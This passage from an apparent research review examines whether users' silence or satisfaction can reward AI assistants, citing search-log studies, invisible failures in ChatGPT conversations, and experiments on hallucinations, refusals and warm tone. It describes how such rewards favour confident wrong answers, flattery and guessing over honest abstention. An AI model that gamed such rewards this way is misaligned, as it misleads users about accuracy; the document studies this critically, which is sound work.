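Rephrased queries also offer evidence about whether a search succeeded. According to Williams and colleagues, Hassan and others predicted success better from the queries people typed than from their clicks, and best from both together. But a long series of queries is ambiguous. Someone who sends six queries about Lisbon may be happily planning a holiday or failing to find out when the airport bus leaves, and the number of queries alone isn't enough to tell which. Hassan and colleagues studied this in 2014 as the difference between struggling and exploring.

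Short sessions are also ambiguous. *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018) found that people give up quickly when the results are terrible and finish quickly when the results are very good. Most measures of effort therefore don't rise or fall steadily with satisfaction, although the number of clicks that led to at least a minute on a page did rise steadily. A rule that rewards quick endings would give similar scores to the best and worst results.

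*Struggling and Success in Web Search* (Odijk, White and colleagues, 2015), a study of logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing, observes that struggling frustrates searchers even if they eventually succeed. If a developer trains an assistant on satisfaction, a correct answer that takes three attempts may therefore score worse than a wrong one given immediately.

One remedy is to collect some explicit judgements from users and use them to learn how to interpret behaviour. *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric* applied this to whole sequences of actions. Its models outperformed several other measures of search quality on millions of real queries and could distinguish clicks that led to satisfaction from clicks that didn't.

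### Microsoft's Session Success Rate

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a large version of this approach for results pages on which language models write answers. Its measure, the Session Success Rate, is used to compare two versions of the search engine in an A/B test. It isn't a training reward, but it has to solve the same problem.

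Trained judges reviewed complete sessions, each ending after 30 minutes of inactivity. They saw the queries, the user's interactions with the page and a video recording of the search, and at least two judgements went into every item. The judges' verdicts on 6,904 queries were:

| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) | 5,009 |
| Abandoned | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) | 1,895 |

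In this sample, a click is a fairly reliable sign of success, but an abandoned search is about as likely to have succeeded as failed. The researchers deliberately included extra phone sessions and sessions with several queries, which are harder to interpret, so these rates don't represent Bing as a whole. The true share of good abandonment could be noticeably higher or lower.

#### How the measure works

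The judges' verdicts were used to train a model that works from users' behaviour alone, without the videos. For a clicked query, a long visit to the page and no rephrasing count towards success. For an abandoned query, several signs must combine: the user spends a reasonable time on the results page, doesn't immediately scroll down, doesn't scan far through the results and doesn't rephrase in a way that suggests a struggle. Each sign is weak by itself, since a long stay, for example, may mean that the user is reading the answer or that she can't find one.

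The Session Success Rate is the average of the predictions for all the queries in a session:

SSR = (*ŷ*₁ + *ŷ*₂ + … + *ŷ*ₙ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of queries and *ŷ* is the model's prediction for each, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a user fails twice and then succeeds, the session scores 1/3. Hwang and colleagues also tried scoring only the last query, which would give this session a 1, and asking whether any query had succeeded. The average performed best. How a session ended was therefore a poorer summary of it than how the whole session had gone, even with a model to judge whether the ending was a good one.

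The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model correctly identifies. Because 82.4% of the queries succeeded, a model that always guessed success would be 82.4% accurate without identifying any failures. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

On queries it hadn't seen in training, the model scored 0.75 overall and 0.68 on abandoned queries, misjudging about 600 of the 1,895 abandoned ones. An older rule for abandoned queries scored 0.45, worse than guessing. A developer who records only that the user stopped writing has far less to work with than Microsoft, which had data on scrolling, timing and rephrasing, as well as thousands of human judgments.

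#### The 12 experiments

Hwang and colleagues also compared the Session Success Rate with Sessions per User, a measure of how often people return to search, across 12 A/B tests. They chose tests in which Sessions per User had changed significantly and treated the direction of that change as correct.

| Type of change | Agreed | Inconclusive | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
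| Other | 1 | 3 | 1 |

This is encouraging for changes to ranking, but the two measures rarely moved together for other changes, such as those to the wider interface or to how the page makes money. Twelve tests is also a small sample, and Hwang and colleagues say that agreement between the measures doesn't prove that either one captures satisfaction. Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy, since people who believe a wrong answer may well come back.

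In two of the researchers' examples, counting clicks alone would have misled the team. In one, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment, and overall success didn't significantly change. In the other, clicks fell while good abandonment rose. Both times the team investigated further before deciding whether to release the change.

Across about 4,000 other experiments, the Session Success Rate showed a significant change about 2.5 times as often as Sessions per User. This lets Microsoft run tests on fewer users, but a measure can also change often because things other than success affect it. A new page layout, for example, may change how much people scroll without helping them. The researchers therefore don't use the measure when the change being tested interferes with the data it needs, and they use it alongside older measures.

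The judges inferred success from recordings and never asked the users, a limitation that more data won't remove. If the traveller had searched for her fare conditions, read a false statement at the top of the page and left, a judge would have seen a clear question, a clear answer and a user who seemed content. Only a judge who knew or looked up the fare rules would have called it a failure.

### Satisfied with the wrong answer

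People can't always tell whether what they have found is right. For *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* (2012), Singer, Norbisrath and Lewandowski invited 60 adults of various ages to a computer lab in Hamburg and got usable data from 56. Participants had three hours for 12 search tasks. In the simple tasks, they looked for a fact that a single page could supply, such as when the composer of *The Magic Flute* was born. In the complex tasks, they had to combine several sources, for instance to describe the political situation and quality of life in Kazakhstan.

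After each task, participants said whether they had found the correct information, and the researchers graded their answers. Their judgements were more reliable on simple tasks than on complex ones. Some of that difference may come from the grading, because an answer to an open question counted as fully correct only if it covered everything in the researchers' model answer. Still, if people stop searching when they think they have the answer, stopping is better evidence that they found the correct answer when the question is about a simple fact than when it takes several sources to settle.

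In *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared whether searches succeeded with how satisfied users were. The software engineer Matsumura (2018) summarises the results in slides with the same title. In 28.3% of cases the user failed but was satisfied, and in 12.0% the user succeeded but was unsatisfied, so satisfaction and success disagreed in 40.3% of cases.

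These figures imply that at least 32% of satisfied users had failed. The remaining 59.7% of users were either both satisfied and successful or neither. Even if all of them were both, 88.0% of users would have been satisfied, and the 28.3% who were satisfied but failed would make up 32% of that group. A reward that measured satisfaction perfectly would have counted those failures as successes. A different line between success and failure would change the number, and a lab task may not resemble everyday searching.

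The study also examined how satisfaction relates to the documents' readability and credibility and to the user's interest and prior knowledge. Readability is a particular concern with assistants, because a language model can make a false answer as easy to read as a true one.

#### Answers that fit what people already believe

Health searches show one reason why satisfied searchers may not have found the correct answer. *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* studied yes-no medical questions using a survey, human labelling of search results and a large analysis of logs. Physicians supplied consensus answers, which established how often "yes" was correct. Searchers favoured positive information more than those answers justified. The search engine also strongly favoured one side, usually "yes", regardless of the truth.

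Searching doesn't reliably correct people who start out wrong. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* reports that searching changed people's prior beliefs only slightly on a balanced set of medical questions, such as "is congestive heart failure a heart attack?" In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, researchers measured what people believed about medical treatments, and how confident they were, before, during and after a search. They took the correct answers from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports what one already thinks, and anchoring, in which people adjust their first estimate but stay too close to it.

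People's beliefs influence which search results they choose, and *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* notes that those choices, added up over many searchers, can skew rankings learned from them. Averaging over more users doesn't correct the skew when they share the same mistake. An assistant trained on conversation endings could be skewed in the same way if people silently accept agreeable answers and question unwelcome ones, but these studies covered search results and didn't test that.

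### From a results page to a single answer

The search finding that applies best to assistants is that a rephrased query and the absence of one differ in what they indicate. There is no obvious reason why silence would be a clearer signal in chat than in search. Developers could also use human judgments, as Microsoft did, by having people review a sample of silent endings before deciding how to score silence. Those reviewers would have to check the answers as well as the users' behaviour to learn about accuracy.

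The percentages don't carry over to chat, because Li and colleagues' figures describe Google in 2008 and the 53.2% in Microsoft's sample comes from pages that mix links, snippets and generated answers. Scrolling also means something different in a chat, since everyone has to scroll to read a long answer. Hwang and colleagues warn that the link between behaviour and success may not hold in a new interface, so human judges would need to check it again.

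A results page usually shows competing sources, while a chat answer usually gives one account. If the traveller had searched the web, she might have seen a travel site promising a full refund directly above the airline's own page saying that her fare was non-refundable. The contradiction would have given her a reason to click or search again. The assistant gave her one confident reply and nothing to compare it with. Users therefore probably leave without following up on a wrong answer more often in chat than in search, though this is inferred from the design of the two products, not measured. Search helps less when several results repeat the same error, as the tilt towards "yes" in health results suggests they may.

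An assistant also has more ways to please users than a traditional search engine, which mostly chooses among texts other people wrote. The assistant writes its own text and can adjust the tone, the length and the last sentence. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of search through chat, found that people were more satisfied with sessions in which more responses exceeded their expectations and less satisfied with those in which more fell short. The correlations were small (0.17 and −0.14), so expectations explain only a little of people's satisfaction. But a confident wrong answer can meet an expectation as well as a correct one, and an honest "I don't know" may well disappoint.

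Chat can make errors easier for developers to find than search does, because users can say what went wrong. An unhappy searcher can only type another query or leave, and neither shows what the problem was. Someone talking to an assistant can reply "that's not what my ticket says", which is much easier to interpret than a missing click. But users will only send such a reply if they notice the mistake.

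## Do users speak up when an answer is wrong or uncertain?

Users usually don't speak up, judging by ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof analysed 100,000 of these conversations and classed 63% as failures, a broad category that covers wrong, off-target and inadequate answers. In 12% of the failures, the user visibly reacted, for instance by correcting the assistant or repeating the request. In 79%, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, which Potts and Sudhof call an invisible failure. The remaining 9% were mixed, because the user objected to one problem and missed another.

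A developer who trains on silence needs to know how often conversations without a complaint fail, which these percentages don't show. Potts and Sudhof found 49,368 invisible failures and 37,443 conversations with no failure, so roughly 57% of the conversations without a complaint had failed. That is only about six points below the 63% failure rate for all conversations, so the lack of a complaint revealed little about whether a conversation had failed, much as the lack of a rephrased query revealed little about whether a web search had worked.

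### How the conversations got their labels

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote, without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof sampled from the English chats after removing explicit or adversarial ones and those in which ChatGPT refused immediately, so their figures can't show how people react to an outright refusal.

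Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first checked each conversation turn by turn for 63 signals. Fifty concerned the assistant, such as a factual error or false confidence, and 13 concerned the user, such as frustration or abandoning the thread. Opus 4.6 then used a short report of the signals, without the conversation itself, to decide whether the conversation had failed, whether the failure was visible, and which of eight recurring patterns it fitted. Potts and Sudhof call these patterns archetypes, and one conversation can fit several.

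Three archetypes are by far the most common, and each of them alone outnumbers the visible failures:

| Archetype | What goes wrong | How it might look for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The conversation stops with the need unmet, and the user doesn't say so | The assistant explains fare types in general, and she leaves without learning about her own |
| Silent mismatch | The assistant plausibly answers a different question | She asks whether she can get her money back and reads how to change the date |
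| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | The assistant promises a full refund on a non-refundable fare |

### How far to trust the labels

Nobody asked the users whether they had got what they needed. A language model judged the answers later, and it may have marked an answer as inadequate when the user wanted only a rough idea and left content. It may also have missed errors in fields where it performs poorly.

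Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the two models read the conversations, kappa was 0.62 for the type of failure and only 0.16 for the walkaway. When they worked from the signal reports, it rose to 0.84 and 0.81, and Potts and Sudhof adopted the reports for that reason. But two models reading the same report will agree more than two reading the full conversation, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the report described the conversation fairly. Kappa was 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error, which is one of the signals that go into the report.

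Another problem with the walkaway label is that the abrupt ending counts as part of the evidence for it. The labelling model's instructions include the line "the absence of a signal IS the signal". The model is also meant to look for an unmet need and a last answer that falls short, so an abrupt ending alone shouldn't be enough. But satisfied people often leave without a goodbye, and it would be circular to use the number of walkaways to show that silence means failure. The confidence trap is somewhat better evidence because it depends on an error in the answer.

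Conversation length matters even more. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no opportunity to correct anything, which means a failure there is almost bound to count as invisible. The invisible share of failures is 79% across all conversations but 50% among the longer ones. The 50% figure is the fairer measure of how often people let a failure pass while they are still talking to the assistant, though it may be too low for users in general, since some will have kept talking precisely because they noticed a problem. The 79% figure is still relevant to a developer who labels every ending, because the logs also include single-message conversations.

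#### The same requests with newer models

To test whether the failures were limited to older models, Potts and Sudhof had four newer ones (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The original answers failed in 41.7% of cases, and the newer models failed in fewer than 10%. Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of similar models, so it may have missed errors it would make itself, but lenient grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

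Most of the remaining failures were again invisible. This was nearly inevitable because no user ever saw the new answers, so it isn't evidence about whether people complain more or less than they used to. The lower failure rate does make silence look like a good signal on average, although users have become no better at catching the errors that remain. If fewer than 10% of answers fail, more than 90% of silent endings follow an adequate answer even if no user ever complains.

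Some habits that lead to silent mismatches also persisted. The original models skipped a needed clarifying question in 39.5% of the 2,000 answers, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 21.7%. Unstated assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%.

### Errors that show themselves

Visible failures were most over-represented in conversations about software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that experts dominate this field, and that they can check the answers and are inclined to challenge them. Code that doesn't run also often produces an error message that the user can paste into the chat. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing, where a competent text can miss what the user wanted without containing an identifiable error.

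Programmers lose much of this advantage when nothing crashes. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied non-functional requirements, properties of a whole system, such as privacy, that a simple test can't check. Programmers used GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant to judge whether iTrust, a health-records system built as a testbed, met requirements from HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules. For each requirement, the assistant said how fully the code met it, why, and where the relevant code was. The programmers rated their agreement from 1 to 4, with 3 meaning "agree", and the researchers compared the assistant's answers with those of two experts.

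| Part of the answer | Match with the experts (0 to 1) | Programmers' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| How fully the code met the requirement | 0.381 | 3.27 |
| Reasoning | 0.520 | 3.31 |
| Location in the code | 0.203 | 3.34 |

The first and last scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the assistant's claims that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The reasoning score measures similarity in meaning to the experts' text, so 0.520 doesn't mean that 52% of the reasoning was correct. The location score looks inconsistent with the precision of 0.151 and recall of 0.142 that the researchers report, which would give an F1 score below 0.15. Either way, the programmers gave their highest rating to the part with the lowest score.

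In one case, the requirement was about procedures for creating passwords, but the assistant cited a file that resets them. The participant strongly agreed with the assistant. The file name would have looked right to anyone who didn't open the file and think about the difference.

These programmers often followed up. The 34 conversations that passed the quality checks averaged about 12 turns, and the researchers labelled 195 of the 406 turns as follow-ups. So people can ask many further questions without discovering that the answer they are building on is wrong.

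Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also tested 21 possible predictors of satisfaction with a conversation and kept three. Satisfaction was lower when responses were longer and when the assistant gave information in more turns, and higher when it took the initiative. The number of information-giving turns was almost perfectly correlated with the total number of turns (0.98), so the programmers may have just preferred shorter conversations. Task success was among the predictors dropped. The analysis covered only 32 conversations, so correctness may still have mattered, but any effect wasn't strong enough to stand out. The researchers warn developers against optimising an agent for these predictors, since doing so might only make its wrong answers more convincing.

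### Wrong answers compared with refusals

The programmers apparently failed to notice the errors. People can also doubt an answer and still prefer it to none, as Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, an experiment with 599 people in the United States. Each participant saw 18 general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as health and law, each with a reply that seemed to come from a live AI system. Some replies were correct and some were hallucinations, which the researchers made by having a language model alter important details of the correct reply. One question, for example, was whether American lawyers may lie for a client. The correct reply was no, and the hallucination was that they may bend the truth and exaggerate if it helps the case.

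The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One saw no refusals, two saw 2 refusals among the 18 replies, and two saw 4. In one group of each pair, the refusal was a bare statement that the system was unable to answer. In the other it came with a reason, either that the system hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The averages for the four groups that saw refusals were:

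| Group | Correct | Hallucination | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants recognised the hallucinations to some extent. They rated them about 0.8 points lower than correct answers for accuracy, also on a five-point scale, and 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for satisfaction. But they were 1.1 to 1.8 points more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals. In three of the four groups, all but the one with rare, explained refusals, the satisfaction gap between hallucinations and refusals was more than twice the gap between correct answers and hallucinations.

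Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when they were rare. When they were frequent, the gain was 0.18 points and not statistically significant. Even rare refusals with a reason slightly lowered average satisfaction across all 18 replies, which was 3.21 in that group and 3.38 in the group that never saw a refusal.

#### The need for closure

Nahar and colleagues measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Contrary to their prediction, people with a high need for closure didn't dislike individual refusals, relative to replies that gave an answer, any more than other people did. The gap between the two kinds of reply was about 1.9 points at every level of need for closure.

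People with a high need for closure were somewhat worse at telling correct replies from hallucinations. They rated correct replies 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. They also rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall.

Across all participants, refusals made no significant difference to the overall rating of the system, which covered qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. A company that asks customers about the product in general might therefore miss the large penalty for refusing that it would find by scoring each answer separately.

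#### Ratings are not departures

The experiment measured how satisfied participants were with the replies. Participants couldn't respond to the system and had to go through all 18 questions, so a low rating for a refusal doesn't show whether they would have left or asked again. A developer would need other data to learn which replies end a conversation.

The set-up probably also made people more suspicious than usual, because every reply that gave an answer came with a question about its accuracy, and half of those replies were false. Someone who isn't thinking about accuracy may find a hallucination nearly as satisfying as the truth. On the other hand, the one-sentence refusals were unusually unhelpful. A good assistant that can't answer will often say what it does know or suggest where to look, and people may like such a reply much better.

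### Checking somewhere else

A user who doubts an answer can check it in another tab without telling the assistant. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded what people did with a chatbot's answer when they were free to check it. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and links to sources, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button for a web search, or go anywhere else online, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

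Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answer by writing to it, consulting another AI tool or opening an ordinary website. Checking depended on the person instead. On ordinary websites, 82 participants checked all six answers, 63 checked none and only 54 checked some. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check elsewhere and more likely to ask the chatbot itself further questions.

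On any given question, more than 60% of participants checked by opening at least one other page, but only 21% to 24% sent the chatbot a message. The company that runs the chatbot would not have seen most of this checking in its logs.

Checking also had limited benefit. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a participant chose the right answer were about eight times higher if the chatbot had started out right. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't predict better answers, although people who tended to consult other AI tools did better. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake. The researchers also think many people stopped at the first source that agreed with the chatbot.

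#### A friendly tone

Part of the experiment compared a neutral chatbot, which answered plainly, with a warm one that gave the same answer with emojis and emotional language, began with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of siding with it if it was warm rather than neutral (*p* = 0.03). The effect on correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057), so warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided what to trust.

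The warm chatbot's closing offer openly invited a follow-up, but it had no detectable effect on whether people wrote back. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether they checked elsewhere. In this experiment, a change of tone could make a wrong answer more persuasive without detectably changing the number of messages.

Real users probably check less than these participants did. The researchers placed a search button under every answer, and many people dropped out when they learned they had to install a tracking extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed. The finding that correctness didn't predict checking also applies only to questions the participants knew little about. Errors would be easier to spot in a familiar subject.

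### Asking again after a wrong answer

Unlike these studies, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) directly compares chat with ordinary search. It describes two randomised experiments by researchers at Microsoft. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and had to choose between two SUVs. The better one had more cargo space per unit of length with the rear seats folded down. In the first experiment, 90 people made five such choices. Some used a search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool based on the language model GPT-3.5 that wrote out an answer.

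For the last choice, the researchers picked a car that the language model tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model gave the car's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest.

| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
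| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On routine questions, people using the language model were as accurate as those using ordinary search and took half the time. On the last question, their accuracy dropped without their noticing. Of the 51 people using the language model, 30 asked one question and then decided, and 23 of those 30 had received a wrong answer. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again, even though it implied that a large SUV had a tiny boot. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

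The 11 people who made four or more queries all chose correctly, but they had asked for one measurement at a time, and the tool answered those simpler questions correctly from the start. Their success therefore doesn't show that persistence exposed the error. Repeating a question in the same words wouldn't have helped, because the researchers set the tool to give the same answer to the same query every time, according to the published version of the study, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). The tool also couldn't refer back to earlier questions, so a follow-up took more effort than in a normal chat.

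#### Marking the doubtful figures

The second experiment tested the effect of showing users the model's uncertainty. All 120 participants used a language model, this time GPT-3, for three choices, with an error likely on the third. One group saw plain text. A second group saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the more probable figures in green. On the third choice, 26% of the plain-text group were correct, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

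The improvement came largely from people asking again. Spatharioti and colleagues counted meaningful follow-ups among participants whose first query had covered the whole comparison, so that a complete answer would have left them nothing to ask:

| | After a reliable answer (second choice) | After an error-prone answer (third choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Coloured figures | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

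The plain-text row allows a rough comparison of silence after correct and wrong answers. All 19 people received a correct answer on the second choice and a wrong one on the third, and they were equally quiet both times, so in this small group silence did not indicate whether an answer was correct. People asked again more often when coloured figures showed uncertainty on the third choice, but only about half did so. The rest settled for one answer, even though the figure that decided the question carried a red warning.

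Asking again was very likely to bring the right figure in this experiment, because the researchers had supplied the model with the true measurements for every query except the first one about the third choice. A real assistant may repeat its error or defend it. The highlighting also depended on the model being unsure when it was wrong, and the researchers chose a case where it was unsure. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also old models, and a current assistant would probably get the 4Runner right, so the experiment is better evidence about how people react to errors than about how often they meet them.

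Showing doubt had at most a modest effect on how people rated the tool. The plain-text group, which was misled most often, gave slightly higher average ratings than the other groups for both experience and reliability. It rated the experience at 4.2 out of 5, against 3.9 for red only and 3.7 for both colours. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (*p* = 0.06). Reliability ratings averaged 4.1 for plain text, 3.8 for red only and 4.0 for both colours.

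## When does a reward for silence favour confidence over accuracy?

Whether users question an answer depends on its wording as well as its accuracy, and a simple probability model can show what a reward for silence then favours. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*. Users follow up with probability fC if it is correct, fW if it is wrong, and fA if the assistant abstains by saying it doesn't know. The reward is 1 for silence and 0 for a follow-up. The follow-up rates in this model are invented, so it illustrates how the reward works but doesn't estimate the size of its effects.

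The expected reward for answering is

*p* × (1 − fC) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − fW),

and the expected reward for abstaining is 1 − fA.

### Confident, hedged and missing answers

Suppose the airline's assistant gets 60% of fare questions right. It can state its answer confidently, give the same answer with a warning that it may be wrong, or decline to answer.

| Reply | Follow-up if right | Follow-up if wrong | Expected reward | Chance that a silent user got a right answer |
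|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Hedged | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Abstention | – | – | 0.30 (fA = 0.7) | – |

The confident and hedged answers are equally accurate, so the gap of 0.24 between them comes entirely from users' reactions. Out of 100 answers of either kind, 40 are wrong. When the answers are confident, users question 12 of the wrong ones and 6 of the 60 right ones. When the answers are hedged, they question 24 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. Hedging therefore leads users to question 12 more wrong answers, but also 12 more right ones. A traveller about to lose the price of a ticket would probably welcome that trade-off, but the reward counts all 24 extra follow-ups as failures.

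At these rates, greater accuracy can't make a hedged answer earn more than a confident one. A hedged answer that was always right would earn 0.70, the same as a confident answer that was always wrong.

The last column of the table shows how little the developer learns from silence. Users are silent after 82% of confident answers, and 54% of confident answers are both right and followed by silence (0.6 × 0.9). A confident answer followed by silence therefore has a 66% chance of being right (54/82), compared with 60% for confident answers overall. If users caught 90% of the errors, that chance would be 93%. The expected reward would then fall from 0.82 to 0.58, even though the answers would be no worse.

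A puzzle experiment suggests that the invented rates for hedged answers are plausible. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model chose one to place. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to rely on the model's message. When the model gave its usual message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the researchers added an exact description of the chosen piece and, for wrong placements, an expression of doubt, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones.

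If acceptance is treated as silence, participants who saw the second version did not accept 64% of wrong placements (fW = 0.64) and 26% of correct ones (fC = 0.26). At 60% accuracy, a reward for acceptance would average about 0.59 for this version and about 0.78 for the usual message, so it would favour the less informative message. The 0.78 figure assumes that people who couldn't tell right from wrong accepted both kinds of placement about equally often. Participants only stated how they would respond, and their choices had no effect on the recorded puzzle.

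Unlike a real assistant, the researchers also knew which placements were wrong. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which flagged errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. Poorly placed hedges like these prompt follow-ups but catch few additional errors, so a reward that discouraged them would do little harm.

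### When guessing pays

An assistant that doesn't know the answer can guess or abstain. Guessing earns more if it leads to fewer follow-ups on average:

*p* × fC + (1 − *p*) × fW < fA.

If users question wrong answers more often than right ones (fW > fC), this rearranges to

*p* > (fW − fA) / (fW − fC).

The right-hand side is a threshold. The reward favours answering if the assistant's chance of being right is above it, and abstaining if the chance is below it. A common alternative for tests with known answers gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average score for guessing is then *p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.5.

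The table compares the two rules with fC fixed at 0.1. To make the scores comparable, the last column rescales the silence reward so that a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0.

| fW | fA | Threshold for guessing | Rescaled score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Below 0, so guessing always pays | +0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

In the first row, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0.70, while admitting ignorance scores 0.30. In the second, users catch nearly all errors, but they follow up on abstentions so often that the reward still favours guessing when the assistant expects to be wrong almost three times out of four. The silence reward matches the +1/−1 rule only in the third row. Whether the reward favours honesty therefore depends both on how often users catch errors and on how they respond to "I don't know".

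Few measurements of fA exist. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on real conversations, notes that users often respond negatively even when the model is right to refuse a sensitive request. This suggests that fA is high, although users may be more inclined to argue when the assistant refuses on safety grounds than when it lacks the facts.

#### The comparison with exams

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this incentive in tests of language models, comparing the models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining always scores 0 and a guess might score 1, so the best strategy is always to answer, however unsure the model is. Of the ten prominent benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

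This kind of grading is a special case of the silence model in which users never question a right answer and always question everything else (fC = 0, fW = 1, fA = 1), so the threshold is 0. When users catch few errors, rewarding silence creates a stronger incentive to guess than the exam does, because the exam gives a wrong answer the same score as a blank, whereas in the first row of the table above a wrong answer scores much better.

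*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. A model should then guess only if its probability of being right is greater than *t*. The threshold in the silence model is this same *t* after rescaling. An examiner can decide what an abstention is worth, but a developer who rewards silence leaves that to users' habits.

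Published test results show how much the choice matters. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini almost always answered, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained about half the time. Kalai and colleagues used the same questions to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro with and without a consistency check, in which the model wrote two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives each model's average score under five rules, based on these real test results and still using the invented follow-up rates, with fC at 0.1.

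| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / no answer (%) | 24 / 75 / 1 | 22 / 26 / 52 | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| Right answers only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| +1 / −1 / 0 | −0.51 | −0.04 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Silence, fW = 0.3, fA = 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Silence, fW = 0.9, fA = 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
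| Silence, fW = 0.9, fA = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

If users catch few errors, o4-mini earns 0.20 more than its more careful successor under a reward for silence, although three quarters of its answers are wrong. It also scores higher when only right answers count, but by just 0.02. If users catch 90% of errors, the successor earns the higher reward for silence.

In the Gemini columns, the check removed 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 34% of the removed answers were right. That is above the threshold of 0.25 in the fifth row of the table, where the silence reward penalises the check, and below the threshold of 0.5 in the sixth, where the reward favours it. Users catch the same share of errors in both rows.

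#### Models trained on different scores

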